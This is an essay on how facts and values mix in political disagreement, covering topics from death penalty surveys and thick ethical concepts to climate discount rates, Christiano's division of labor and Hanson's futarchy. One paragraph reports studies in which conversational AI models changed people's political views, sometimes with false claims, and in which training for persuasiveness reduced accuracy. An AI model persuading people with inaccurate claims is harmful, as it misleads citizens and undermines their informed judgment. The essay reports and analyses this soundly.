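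One reason may be that many people already know that courts make mistakes. In Ellsworth and Ross's survey, 46 percent of the death penalty's supporters believed that innocent people had been executed. In a 2000 poll, 80 percent of Americans thought this had happened in the past five years. Supporters who believe this have already decided, at least roughly, that they can accept some wrongful executions. A new statistic would change their minds only if the number were higher than they had imagined and above the limit of what they could accept, and where they set that limit is a value judgment.

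*Public opinion on wrongful convictions swayed by entertainment series, study finds* (University of Kansas, 2019) describes an experiment by Robert Norris and Kevin Mullinix in which accounts of particular wrongful convictions changed opinions more than facts and figures did. A single case is almost no evidence of how often courts convict innocent people, so a person who responds to the case and ignores the figures is not just correcting an estimate. The story may manipulate them, or it may help them understand what they had already agreed to, as visiting a slaughterhouse might. It is hard to say whether a model that only adds missing facts is right to leave this change out.

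### Disagreement when nobody is hurt

People who disagree about the death penalty disagree about both facts and values. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tried to remove the factual disagreement by writing stories about offensive acts that hurt nobody. In one, a woman cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. They presented the stories to 360 adults and children, rich and poor, in Brazil and the United States.

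Students at elite universities mostly regarded the acts as matters of custom or personal taste. Most of the other participants, especially in Brazil, thought they were morally wrong. The researchers asked whether anyone had been hurt, because participants who condemned the acts might have imagined a harm that the stories left out, such as the family getting ill from the dog meat. The groups still differed after the researchers took the answers into account. Among people who condemned the acts, feelings about the acts predicted their judgments better than beliefs about harm did.

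Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward (2014), in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*, argue that people automatically see victims in such stories, even when the writer has tried to leave them out. If so, asking people about harm may not reveal all the harm they see, and some of the disagreement might be factual. But people may also see a victim because they have already condemned the act. Someone who is disgusted by the family's dinner may start worrying about the children. Convincing her that the children are fine would then not remove her disgust, and she would probably find another reason to condemn the dinner.

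### Do experts who know the facts agree?

Economists know many of the facts that ordinary voters lack, so their disagreements are a test of which disagreements would remain if voters were informed. In a 1953 essay, *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman claimed that disputes about policy come mostly from different predictions. His example was the minimum wage. He thought supporters and opponents both wanted workers to earn a living wage but disagreed about whether a legal minimum would help or put the poorest out of work.

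Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba (1998) examined a similar question in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*. They asked labor and public economics specialists at 40 leading American research universities for their opinions of various policies, their best estimates of the quantities that matter to those policies, and their values, such as how they would weigh efficiency against equality. The economists' opinions of the policies were more closely related to their values than to their estimates.

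This counts against Friedman, but less than it first appears. The economists' estimates differed widely, so they still had much factual disagreement to resolve. Each estimate also covers only one of the facts relevant to a policy, while a question about redistribution is almost a question about the policy itself. An economist's answer to that question may also depend on other factual beliefs, such as why people are poor. The survey does show that experts on a subject don't necessarily agree on what to do about it, and that their estimates alone wouldn't reveal why they disagree.

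### Informed opinion on abortion

Experiments on whole populations are rarely possible, which is one reason to estimate informed opinion statistically. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, did this with American surveys from 1988 and 1992, using the quiz-based method that Ahlstrom-Vij later adopted. He estimated that an informed public would be more conservative than the actual one on some issues and more progressive on others. On abortion, it would be more supportive of a woman's right to choose.

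It is unclear what the less informed were missing. Quizzes of this kind ask which party controls the House of Representatives or what job a certain politician holds, and learning such facts would not make anyone more favorable to abortion rights. Researchers use the quiz as a proxy for other knowledge, some of which could be relevant. People who follow politics may be more likely to know how early in pregnancy most abortions happen, or what women do where abortion is illegal. If they support abortion rights because they know such things, the estimate does correct for a false or missing belief.

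But people who follow politics also read different newspapers and have different friends from people who don't, and they may have picked up, along with the facts, the moral outlook common among educated people. The statistical model compares people of similar background, but only as far as the survey records it. If the survey records religion only by name, for example, the model can't distinguish a Catholic who attends Mass every day from one who hasn't been in years. If the second knows more about politics and is also more in favor of abortion rights, the model would treat the difference in their views as an effect of information. It would then predict that the first would become more supportive of abortion rights if she knew more about politics, even though the difference may come from her stronger faith.

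The ideal behind the method requires far more knowledge than any quiz measures. In *The Impact of Information Effects* (2003), Althaus quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who defined people's interests as the preferences they would have with perfect information, including what they would know if they had lived out the consequences of each choice before making it. A woman deciding whether to have an abortion would have to know both what it is like to raise the child and what it is like never to have had it. A survey about politicians cannot estimate what she would then decide, let alone what she would think the law should allow others to decide.

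Researchers can check such an estimate by telling people the facts they lack. If the better informed support abortion rights because of those facts, learning them should move other people's opinions about as far as the model predicts. If it doesn't, the model has measured something other than the effect of those facts. The death penalty studies are a reason for caution, since dozens of hours of instruction often changed students' opinions only slightly.

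### Changing a belief without changing the policy

Some experiments measure people's beliefs, concerns and policy views separately. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva gave Americans information about income inequality in the US. People who received it became much more worried about inequality but hardly changed their views on most taxes and benefits. The researchers attributed this partly to distrust of government, since someone can think inequality is a serious problem without trusting the government to solve it.

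The estate tax was an exception. When the researchers told people how few estates have to pay it, support for raising it roughly doubled. Many of those people had presumably opposed an increase because they thought the tax would fall on families like their own. They may have changed their minds about the tax without changing their view of what the rich owe to everyone else.

In a conversation, a speaker can search for the particular belief that the other person's opinion depends on, which the writer of an essay for everyone cannot do. Language models now make such conversations easy to hold with many people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. The models changed people's opinions most when they filled their messages with factual claims. Hause Lin and colleagues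 (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, found that models also changed voters' preferences between candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, mainly by offering facts and evidence rather than by using psychological tricks.

These results suggest that many political opinions do depend on factual beliefs. However, some of the claims were false, and in Hackenburg's experiments, the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. People who change their minds because of a false claim show that their opinion depends on their factual beliefs, but they move further from what they would think if they were informed.

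The experiments also measured support for policies and candidates, which can change even when people's values don't. A tenant who hears from a chatbot that rent control reduces the supply of housing may turn against it because she still wants a home that people like her can afford. To learn whether her values changed, the researchers would have to ask her before and after the conversation how much she thinks landlords should give up for tenants.

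## Which questions mix fact and value so closely that neither can be settled first?

To find out whether a tenant's values changed along with her opinion of rent control, researchers would need to ask her some questions that are only about facts and others that are only about values. But many political questions mix the two. If they ask whether rents in her city are exorbitant, her answer depends on both what tenants pay and what she thinks a landlord can fairly charge. Facts and values mix less visibly when people decide that they have enough evidence to believe something, and when they judge how much of one good to give up for another.

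### Words that describe and judge

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts like courage, treachery and brutality "thick". Calling an act treacherous condemns it and also gives some idea of what happened. "Wrong" is a thin concept because it condemns the act without describing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams thought that facts about the world guide people in applying a thick concept, and that when the concept applies, it often gives someone a reason to act.

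Some philosophers conclude that facts and values cannot always be separated. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, uses the example of the word "cruel". Telling a parent that her child's teacher is very cruel already criticizes him as a teacher. But a historian can also use the word simply to explain an event, by writing that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion. Putnam argues that nobody can say what the word describes without using "cruel" or a synonym. "Causing deep suffering" is inadequate because surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anesthetics, usually without being cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to keep them from ever using their gift may also be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. Putnam thinks that to know which acts to call cruel, a person must be able to see those acts, at least in imagination,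 as someone who objects to cruelty would.

If he is right, a government could not send experts to count the cruel prisons and then ask citizens how much they mind cruelty, because the experts would already have made some of the judgments the government meant to leave to citizens.

Other philosophers think that a thick concept is just a description joined to an evaluation. R. M. Hare pointed out that we can say someone suffered deeply and add that there was nothing wrong in it. Words that express values we reject make this view more plausible, because people who disagree about whether to use such a word can seem to differ only in their evaluation. For example, two people can agree about what a dancer did on stage, but one may call it lewd while the other refuses to because she sees nothing wrong with sexual display.

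Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, defend a version of the view that thick concepts can be divided into description and evaluation, and their version can explain Putnam's examples. On their analysis, an act is courageous, roughly, if someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the harm, and the act is good for that reason. This divides courage into a description and some thin evaluations, but one of the evaluations is inside the description, so nobody can pick out the courageous acts without deciding which goods are worth the risk. Even if thick concepts can be divided, the division need not leave a purely factual part that experts could settle alone.

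### Unemployment and well-being

Scientists use thick concepts too. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. One of her examples is the claim that unemployment lowers well-being.

To test this claim, a researcher must first decide who counts as unemployed. The usual answer is people who are out of work involuntarily, but it is not obvious whether that includes an engineer who turns down a job driving a taxi, or a mother who would work if she could afford childcare. The researcher must then decide what well-being is. Alexandrova describes three answers from psychologists: a balance of good feelings over bad ones, satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and flourishing, which includes competence,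 close relationships and a sense of meaning.

The choice of how to measure well-being can change the result. *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (Knabe et al., 2010) compared employed and unemployed people in Germany. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives. But they felt about as good over the course of a day, because during the hours that others spent at work, they could do things they enjoyed more. So unemployment lowers well-being if well-being is life satisfaction, but may not if it is how people feel from hour to hour. More data of the same kind would not settle which of these matters. A modeler who included "unemployment lowers well-being" among the facts that informed citizens know would be giving them an opinion about what makes a life go well.

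The philosopher Ernest Nagel suggested keeping such opinions out of science by, in effect, putting them in an if-clause. Scientists would report that *if* well-being is life satisfaction, unemployment lowers it, and leave it to others to say what well-being is. Alexandrova rejects this for several reasons. People have held many conceptions of well-being, including knowledge of God and a meditative state. Scientists could not investigate them all, and choosing among them takes a value judgment. Such choices also continue after the start of the research. A researcher who defines well-being as authentic happiness must next decide what makes happiness authentic, and then how to measure it.

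Her main reason is that scientists learn about values by learning facts. Developmental psychologists learned what happened to orphans who grew up in institutions, and so came to think that a secure attachment to a caregiver is crucial to a child's well-being. Asking them only for the facts would waste what they had learned about values. This is a good reason to listen to the psychologists, but it doesn't show that they should decide. They could describe the orphanages to the rest of us, and many of us would probably come to the same conclusion.

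Alexandrova does not want scientists to decide alone either. She warns that they may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or fail to notice that they have taken a view at all. A British Treasury economist once told a civil servant she knew, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Alexandrova proposes that researchers state the value judgments in their measures openly, check whether their findings hold up when people disagree about those judgments, and consult the people concerned. The German findings on unemployment don't hold up under such disagreement, but some findings will. If long commutes made people feel worse, like their lives less and neglect their friends, the dispute about what well-being is would hardly matter to a city planning a railway.

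### How much evidence is enough?

Accepting a claim may involve a value judgment even when the claim contains no thick concepts. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence was strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how probable it had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before the Manhattan Project scientists would set it off.

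Suppose that approving a bad batch of a drug would do harm *L*, that scrapping a good batch would do harm *C*, and that the batch is good with probability *p*. Approving it does less expected harm than scrapping it if (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *pC*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *C*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, a probability just over 50 percent is enough. If poisoning the patients is 999 times as bad as wasting the drug, the probability must be over 99.9 percent. The evidence determines *p*, but setting the threshold requires a value judgment about how *L* compares with *C*.

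Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses, but should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor wants for children and a vet wants for monkeys. The batch might be safe enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so if the laboratory declares it safe or unsafe, it may serve either the doctor or the vet badly. If it gives both the same probability instead, each can weigh the risks.

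Rudner had foreseen this reply and objected that a scientist who announces a probability has already accepted a hypothesis about what that probability is. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view faced "great difficulties". It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and it doesn't resemble science as we know it. For example, physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without saying how likely they are to be true.

 

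Rudner's objection does not refute Jeffrey, because people can have and report a degree of confidence without accepting a further claim about it. The practical difficulties are more serious. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by examining the form in which they must report their results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, calls an outcome "likely" if its probability is at least 66 percent. A scientist whose confidence hovers around that figure has to decide whether to use the word, and may reasonably consider whether using it or leaving it out would mislead people more harmfully.

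Value judgments also affect how scientists arrive at a probability. Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, discusses a model that predicted a minimum alcohol price of 10 rand per drink would prevent 20,585 deaths in South Africa over twenty years. The modelers had divided drinkers into five groups by wealth. With ten groups, they could have seen whether the policy took money from the very poorest. Someone who thought that would be terrible would want ten groups, while someone who cared mainly about saving lives might think the extra detail would distract from a good policy.

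Philosophers have proposed several ways to manage such choices, such as having scientists disclose their values so that readers can allow for them, or having the public tell scientists which values to use. Winsberg thinks neither can work well, because a list of values is not enough. If you ask an expert whether you have time to cross the road before a truck arrives, she needs to know how much delay you would accept to avoid a given risk, not just that you would rather be safe than quick. She also may not know how much of her answer reflects her estimate of the truck's speed and how much reflects her concern for you.

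Winsberg is drawn to having scientists and the public make these choices together, though he sees that the scientists would have to explain the options and might slant them. Often it is simpler to run the model with a range of assumptions, as the South African modelers did when they were unsure how far drinkers would turn to homebrew. They could also run it with both versions of the wealth groups, and if the results supported the policy either way, nobody would need to settle which version was better. This won't work for every choice in a large model, but it can show which ones deserve public debate.

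### Choosing ends and policies together

Ruth and Helen, who disagreed about taxing meat, could both say what they cared about, but not how much animal suffering would justify a given cost to the poor. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought policymakers were normally in this position. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he imagined an official who must move tenants out of buildings due for demolition. The official wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants decent homes, avoid trouble with their new neighbors and persuade people instead of forcing them. Ranking these aims would not help him, because he doesn't want all of one before any of the next. He needs to know how much delay to accept for a given amount of persuasion, and that changes with how much of each he already has.

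Lindblom concluded that people choose their values and their policies at the same time. An official compares a few plans he could carry out, and learns how much he values speed, for example, by noticing which plan he prefers. Lindblom added that people who disagree about values can often agree on a policy, as when liberals and conservatives in Congress both voted to extend old-age insurance. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues against letting citizens vote on values alone, on the similar ground that ends and means are hard to separate.

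Lindblom's official at least finds out what he prefers, but psychologists have found that people's preferences can depend on how they are asked. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two road safety programs for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. One would reduce deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. About two-thirds of participants chose the first, which implies that saving 70 more lives was worth at least $43 million to them, or about $614,000 each. Other participants saw the programs with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Most of their answers implied a value below $614,000 per life.

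Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) argued that people in such experiments often construct a preference when asked for one, and that the question helps shape it. Baruch Fischhoff's *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991) contrasted the view that people have an answer ready for almost any question with the view that they have only a few broad values and must work out the rest. Fischhoff thought people were more likely to have an answer ready when the question was familiar and they had already lived with the consequences of their choices.

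The participants in the road safety experiment surely wanted fewer deaths and lower costs before anyone asked them, and Cohen's principles that rest on no facts could exist in the same way. But many participants seem to have lacked a settled rate of exchange between deaths and costs. This is a problem for Ahlstrom-Vij's claim that a person's informed preferences are their real ones. If a preference depends on how someone asks for it, there may be no single answer the person would give if informed. The model will still produce a number, because its survey data came from asking the question in one way.

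### What is a disaster in a hundred years worth today?

Climate policy depends on a trade-off of this kind. Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage later, so economists need a way to compare the two. They use a social discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year that society must wait for it. Many of them calculate it with a formula named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

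*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *r* is the discount rate, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, δ is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. To someone twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

The best-known dispute about these numbers is between the economists Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, and William Nordhaus, who criticized it in 2007.

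| Input | Stern | Nordhaus | Fact or value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.1% | 1.5% | Mostly value |
| η | 1 | 2 | Both |
| *g* | 1.3% | 2% | Fact |
| *r* = δ + η*g* | 1.4% | 5.5% | Both |

To find what damage in 100 years is worth today, we divide it by (1 + *r*)¹⁰⁰. $1 million of damage is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's. Someone who accepts the first figure should be willing to spend more than fifty times as much to prevent the damage as someone who accepts the second.

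Choosing δ and η involves both facts and values, so economists cannot easily settle *g* and leave the other two to the public. Stern thought it wrong to care less about people because they will be born later, so his δ of 0.1 percent allows only for the chance that humanity will die out, which is a question of fact. Nordhaus chose δ and η so that the formula would match the returns people actually get on their investments. Those returns are also facts, but using them to decide how much we owe to people who are not yet born and cannot invest requires a value judgment. With a δ of 1.5 percent, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for less than a quarter as much as ours.

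η is harder still to classify. How much an extra dollar improves a rich person's life is partly a question about human psychology, though it also depends on what well-being is. Whether to give extra weight to people who are worse off is a question of value. Anyone who answers it for the sake of the climate has also said something about inequality today. If η is 2, it is worth taking a dollar from one person to give 26 cents to another who is half as rich, even if the rest is lost on the way.

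We can see how the inputs interact by combining one economist's δ and η with the other's forecast of growth.

| Present value of $1 million of damage in 100 years | Growth of 1.3% | Growth of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Stern's δ and η | $249,000 | $125,000 |
| Nordhaus's δ and η | $18,000 | $4,700 |

Most of the disagreement comes from δ and η, but they also determine how much the forecast matters. Faster growth halves the present value with Stern's numbers and cuts it by almost three-quarters with Nordhaus's. The effect of η also depends on the forecast. If consumption did not grow, η would make no difference, and if climate change made future people poorer than we are, a higher η would be a reason to do more for them rather than less. A citizen who chose η before seeing any forecast could choose to favor the poor over the rich, but she wouldn't know whether that favored the present or the future.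 She might also reconsider her choice if she learned that it made a million dollars of future damage worth $4,700 today.

Experts disagree less about the discount rate than this dispute suggests. Moritz Drupp and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 of them, mostly economists. The median recommendation was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable, though they disagreed more about the inputs to it. At 2 percent, the damage would be worth about $138,000 today. Frikk Nesje and colleagues (2023) then surveyed philosophers, and their paper's title states the result: *Philosophers and Economists Agree on Climate Policy Paths but for Different Reasons*.

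As Lindblom would have expected, these experts found it easier to agree on a policy than on the values behind it. Most of those in the first survey did not recommend the rate the simple formula gives for their own estimates of δ, η and *g*. Some had reasons to depart from the formula, such as uncertainty about growth. But a model that took only their values as inputs, and calculated the rest, would often have produced a discount rate they did not support.

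## Can citizens choose the ends and leave the means to experts?

Even if facts and values often mix, citizens might be able to supply most of the values while experts supply most of the facts. Patients and surgeons often work this way. A pianist with an injured hand tells the surgeon that she cares more about playing again than about the scar, and the surgeon decides where to cut. In politics, this arrangement has an advantage over modeled participation, because the government still asks citizens about their values instead of estimating what they would say. It stops asking them only the questions that they don't know enough to answer.

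### Christiano's division of labor

Thomas Christiano proposes that citizens choose the aims of society and that legislators, civil servants and experts find ways to achieve them. He developed this proposal in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) and a 2012 essay on deliberation among experts and citizens. Ivanković (2015) explains in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* that the aims include everything citizens value for its own sake and the trade-offs between those things. For example, citizens who want both clean air and cheap electricity must say how much more they would pay for electricity to make the air cleaner by a given amount. Christiano adds that these choices must be definite enough to guide policy, and that citizens may not choose aims that conflict with the equality on which democracy rests.

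Parties and civic groups would put together packages of aims, and citizens would choose among them instead of writing their own. Christiano thinks a party that ignores what people value will not last long. But Ivanković points out that a party seeking votes may add any aim that looks popular, which leaves people voting for packages much broader than their own values. Ruth, who wanted to spare animals pain, might have to vote for a party that also promises cheaper meat. Referendums and small panels of citizens could let people state their aims more directly.

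One of Christiano's two reasons for thinking that people who know little social science can still choose the ends is that they have practice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy, he writes that judging means takes an immense amount of social science, which most people could not learn and still do their own jobs, but that people think about their values and aims every day. A nurse who turns down overtime to have dinner with her children is trading money for something else she values. This practice is less helpful for public decisions, though. The nurse knows what the overtime would have paid, but she gets no practice in weighing this year's electricity bills against floods in 2090. People can also be wrong about what their own values require. Ivanković mentions Emma Bullock's example of a Muslim patient who refuses an intravenous drip because he wrongly thinks it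 would break his fast.

Christiano's other reason is that nobody can identify experts on aims without controversy. In his replies to critics, *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (2015), he adds that citizens may decide for themselves whom to listen to, but a government that officially gave some people more power would be publicly favoring their interests. This argument concerns authority rather than competence, so it could hold even if citizens chose their aims rather badly.

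Experts who are free to choose the means might use that freedom to pursue aims of their own. Christiano's 2012 essay relies on four safeguards against this, which Prijić-Samaržija (2015) describes in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*:

- Solidarity: citizens can rely on experts who share their background and outlook, as miners might rely on an economist who works for their union.
- Overlapping understanding: an economist can explain a theory to a policy analyst, who can explain most of it to a journalist, who can explain the main points to the public. At each step, somebody knows enough to notice some of the mistakes.
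- Competition: experts who work for rival parties look for evidence that the others have missed.
- Sanctions: experts who do careless or dishonest work can lose their reputations and their jobs.

Experts would also have some influence over the aims. According to Ivanković, Christiano lets them filter out aims that conflict with scientific findings. This is harmless if the aim is impossible, such as burning coal without producing any carbon dioxide. But an economist who rules out free public transport as unscientific because it is inefficient has made a value judgment.

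### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposes a much stricter separation. In the system he describes in *Futarchy* (2000), elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. A proposal becomes law if the bets clearly imply that it would raise expected welfare. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he wanted to change how democracies gather information but not how they handle values.

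Hanson complains that democracies often adopt policies that hurt almost everyone, even though some people know better at the time. Putting those people in charge would not solve the problem, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the best informed. A betting market can use their knowledge without anyone having to identify them. People who see that a price is wrong can make money by correcting it, and people who overestimate what they know lose money until they stop. Hanson notes that orange juice futures have improved on government weather forecasts, and that betting markets predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts did. National welfare years after a new law is much harder to predict than printer sales. His later journal article, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), considers 33 issues in the design of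 such a government.

Imagine a country that is deciding whether to close its coal-fired power plants. Its parliament has defined welfare as the average of an income score and a health score, both of which start at 100, and a statistical agency will publish the result in ten years. The decision could go like this:

1. Speculators trade a contract on welfare. In ten years, the seller will pay the buyer $1 for each point of the welfare measure, and the buyer will pay the seller a price that they agree on now.
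2. They trade this contract in two markets. Deals in the closure market count only if the plants close, and deals in the no-closure market count only if the plants stay open. The exchange cancels the rest.
3. A trader named Ana expects welfare to reach 115 if the plants close, so she agrees to pay $110 in the closure market. If the plants close and she is right, she makes $5. If they stay open, she neither gains nor loses.
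4. Other people trade on what they know, until the price settles at $112 in the closure market and $108.50 in the no-closure market.
5. Since the closure price is clearly higher, the closure becomes law.

No citizen or legislator voted on coal, and the speculators may not care about either health or income. But values still affected the result. Suppose that the speculators expected these scores:

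| Expected score | Plants close | Plants stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Income after 3 years | 98 | 103 |
| Health after 3 years | 103 | 101 |
| Income after 10 years | 108 | 113 |
| Health after 10 years | 116 | 104 |

Parliament could have given more weight to income, or asked for the result after three years instead of ten.

| Parliament's measure of welfare | Price if plants close | Price if plants stay open | Decision |
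|---|---|---|---|
| Half income, half health, after 10 years | $112.00 | $108.50 | Close |
| 80% income, 20% health, after 10 years | $109.60 | $111.20 | Keep open |
| Half income, half health, after 3 years | $100.50 | $102.00 | Keep open |

The speculators have the same beliefs in all three cases, but the plants close in only one. With a ten-year horizon, the closure price is higher only if health counts for more than about 29 percent of the total, and nobody can work out whether it should count for that much by getting better at forecasting.

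Parliament must also decide what to measure. Hanson suggests that a nation could start with GDP and add happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. Somebody then has to decide whether the health score should give extra weight to the sickest people, and whether it should include foreigners who live downwind of the plants. Deciding what "clearly" means in Hanson's rule also requires a value judgment, because demanding a bigger gap between the prices would block some harmful laws but also some good ones.

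These value judgments don't count against futarchy, because Hanson leaves the definition of welfare to elected representatives. In a 2007 version of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, he allows the definition to count some actions as good or bad regardless of their results. Parliament could therefore define welfare so that every act of torture lowers the score. He would also have courts strike down some changes to the definition. Without a limit like this, a legislator who wanted a new highway could define welfare to include miles of highway, and the market would probably approve it.

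A more serious difficulty is that parliament must choose the weights before it knows what they will lead to. One member might think 20 percent for health is generous, then be appalled to learn that that weight would keep the coal plants open. If she votes to raise it to 30 percent for that reason, she is choosing her values and her policy together, like Lindblom's official, and giving up the separation Hanson wanted.

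### Can citizens tell whether experts served them?

Jason Brennan argues that if citizens don't know enough to choose the means, they don't know enough to check them either. In *Values-Only Voting?*, on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who chooses the destination and leaves the sailing to a captain he can fire. The owner may not know whether a better captain would have been faster, but he can see whether he is in Bermuda or Haiti.

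Voters are often worse off than that. Brennan imagines that they elect the Full Employment Party, whose only goal is to reduce unemployment as much as possible, and that four years later unemployment has doubled. The party may have failed, or it may have done better than anyone else could have in terrible circumstances. To find out, voters would need to know what other policies would have done, which requires social science they lack. They could ask experts to judge the party, but they would have to know which experts to trust, and Brennan thinks that people who were good at that would probably not need Christiano's division of labor. He also worries that voters might become even worse at evaluating legislators if they left the means entirely to them.

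Christiano originally thought that citizens did not need to know whether anyone was pursuing their aims, as long as someone was. Requiring them to know seemed to mean that they would have to learn much of what experts know. Prijić-Samaržija objected that this left citizens to trust the system blindly. She argued that they needn't understand the experts' theories but should have evidence that the experts are reliable, such as their reputations and safeguards against lying. In his 2015 replies, Christiano says she persuaded him. He now holds that citizens need "reasonable confidence" that others are pursuing their aims, and a way to respond when they lose it.

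He also adopts her suggestion that his four safeguards can provide this confidence. If a party relies on economics that most economists consider seriously deficient, its rivals' experts have good reason to say so, and "alarm bells" go off. Citizens can notice this without being able to judge the economics. After four years of the Full Employment Party, for example, they could find out whether economists who usually disagree had all condemned its policies, and whether unemployment had also doubled in neighboring countries.

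This is a good answer to the claim that citizens can't check anything, but it doesn't answer much of Brennan's objection. Alarms may warn voters about a terrible policy, but they won't show that a tolerable one was worse than some alternative. Voters also have to distinguish real alarms from the opposition's routine ones. The Cato Institute's *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* concludes that the evidence does not support the idea that such shortcuts give voters enough knowledge to govern themselves.

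Christiano's 2019 paper offers contrary evidence. People answer questions about their own food and machines as badly as questions about politics, yet they manage by relying on others. Groups that gain the vote also tend to do better afterward. Christiano cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who argues that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 did much to help Black people in the American South, as well as poor white people whom literacy tests and poll taxes had also burdened. Part of the gain was more school funding. This suggests that voters who know little social science can still get results from politicians, though it is easier to tell that a town has a better school than what unemployment would have been under another party.

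People's ability to check on their government also depends on whom they know. Downs observed that managers and professionals pick up useful political information at work, while dishwashers do not. Christiano hopes to reduce this inequality by giving workers more say in running their firms, through unions or seats on company boards. In studies he cites, union members were better informed than other workers about matters important to both, and politicians in districts with strong unions responded less unequally to rich and poor. He says this research is fairly new and needs further analysis. But if he is right, people's inability to check results is partly a fault of institutions, and a society could address it without taking any decisions away from citizens.

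Futarchy reduces the need for such checks, because speculators who make bad forecasts lose their own money. But nobody would find out what would have happened under the rejected policy. Once the coal plants close, the exchange cancels every deal in the no-closure market, so the forecast of 108.5 is never tested.

Experts may not be able to judge the means either. Jeffrey Friedman argues this in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), which Moore (2021) discusses in *Architects and Engineers*. Solving a social problem requires knowing whether it is real and serious, what causes it, what would help, and what drawbacks the remedy would have, including unintended ones. Most of this requires predicting how other people will behave, which depends on beliefs that experts may not know they hold. If Friedman is right, experts may not know how to achieve the ends that citizens choose, but citizens are still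 entitled to choose them.

Citizens' difficulty in checking results is not in itself a reason to stop them from setting the ends. A shipowner who can't recognize a good captain may never reach Bermuda, but if the captain chose the destination, the owner's wishes wouldn't count at all. But the difficulty does affect ends indirectly. Christiano notes that people can rethink an aim once society has done what it can to achieve it and they see the result. Voters who can't tell which changes came from pursuing full employment will have trouble learning whether it was worth pursuing.

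### Can citizens choose aims without knowing what they cost?

Another of Brennan's objections applies directly to the choice of ends. He allows that people may be able to think about the most abstract principles of justice without much social science, although philosophers dispute this. But parties campaign on more concrete aims, such as protecting the environment or making the economy grow. To choose reasonably between these, citizens would have to know how much growth the country would lose by protecting the environment, and what else it could do with the same resources. Brennan thinks most of them lack the knowledge to work this out.

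Christiano could reply that this is why he asks citizens to choose trade-offs as well as values. A shopper can decide how many peaches she would buy at $2, $4 or $6 a pound before she sees the price. Similarly, without knowing the actual cost, a voter could say that she would pay up to $30 a month more for electricity to prevent a thousand early deaths a year, and leave experts to find out whether preventing them would cost her $10 or $90.

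This works for peaches because the shopper has eaten them before and has only a few prices to consider. A voter's instructions about coal would also have to cover miners' jobs, imported gas and the risk of blackouts, and her view of each might depend on the others. Just four such issues, each with five possible outcomes, would give her 625 combinations to rank. Few people have the patience for this, and most of the combinations will never be available. A voter can choose sensibly if somebody first tells her which combinations are available, but then she is learning facts about means before she has finished choosing her ends.

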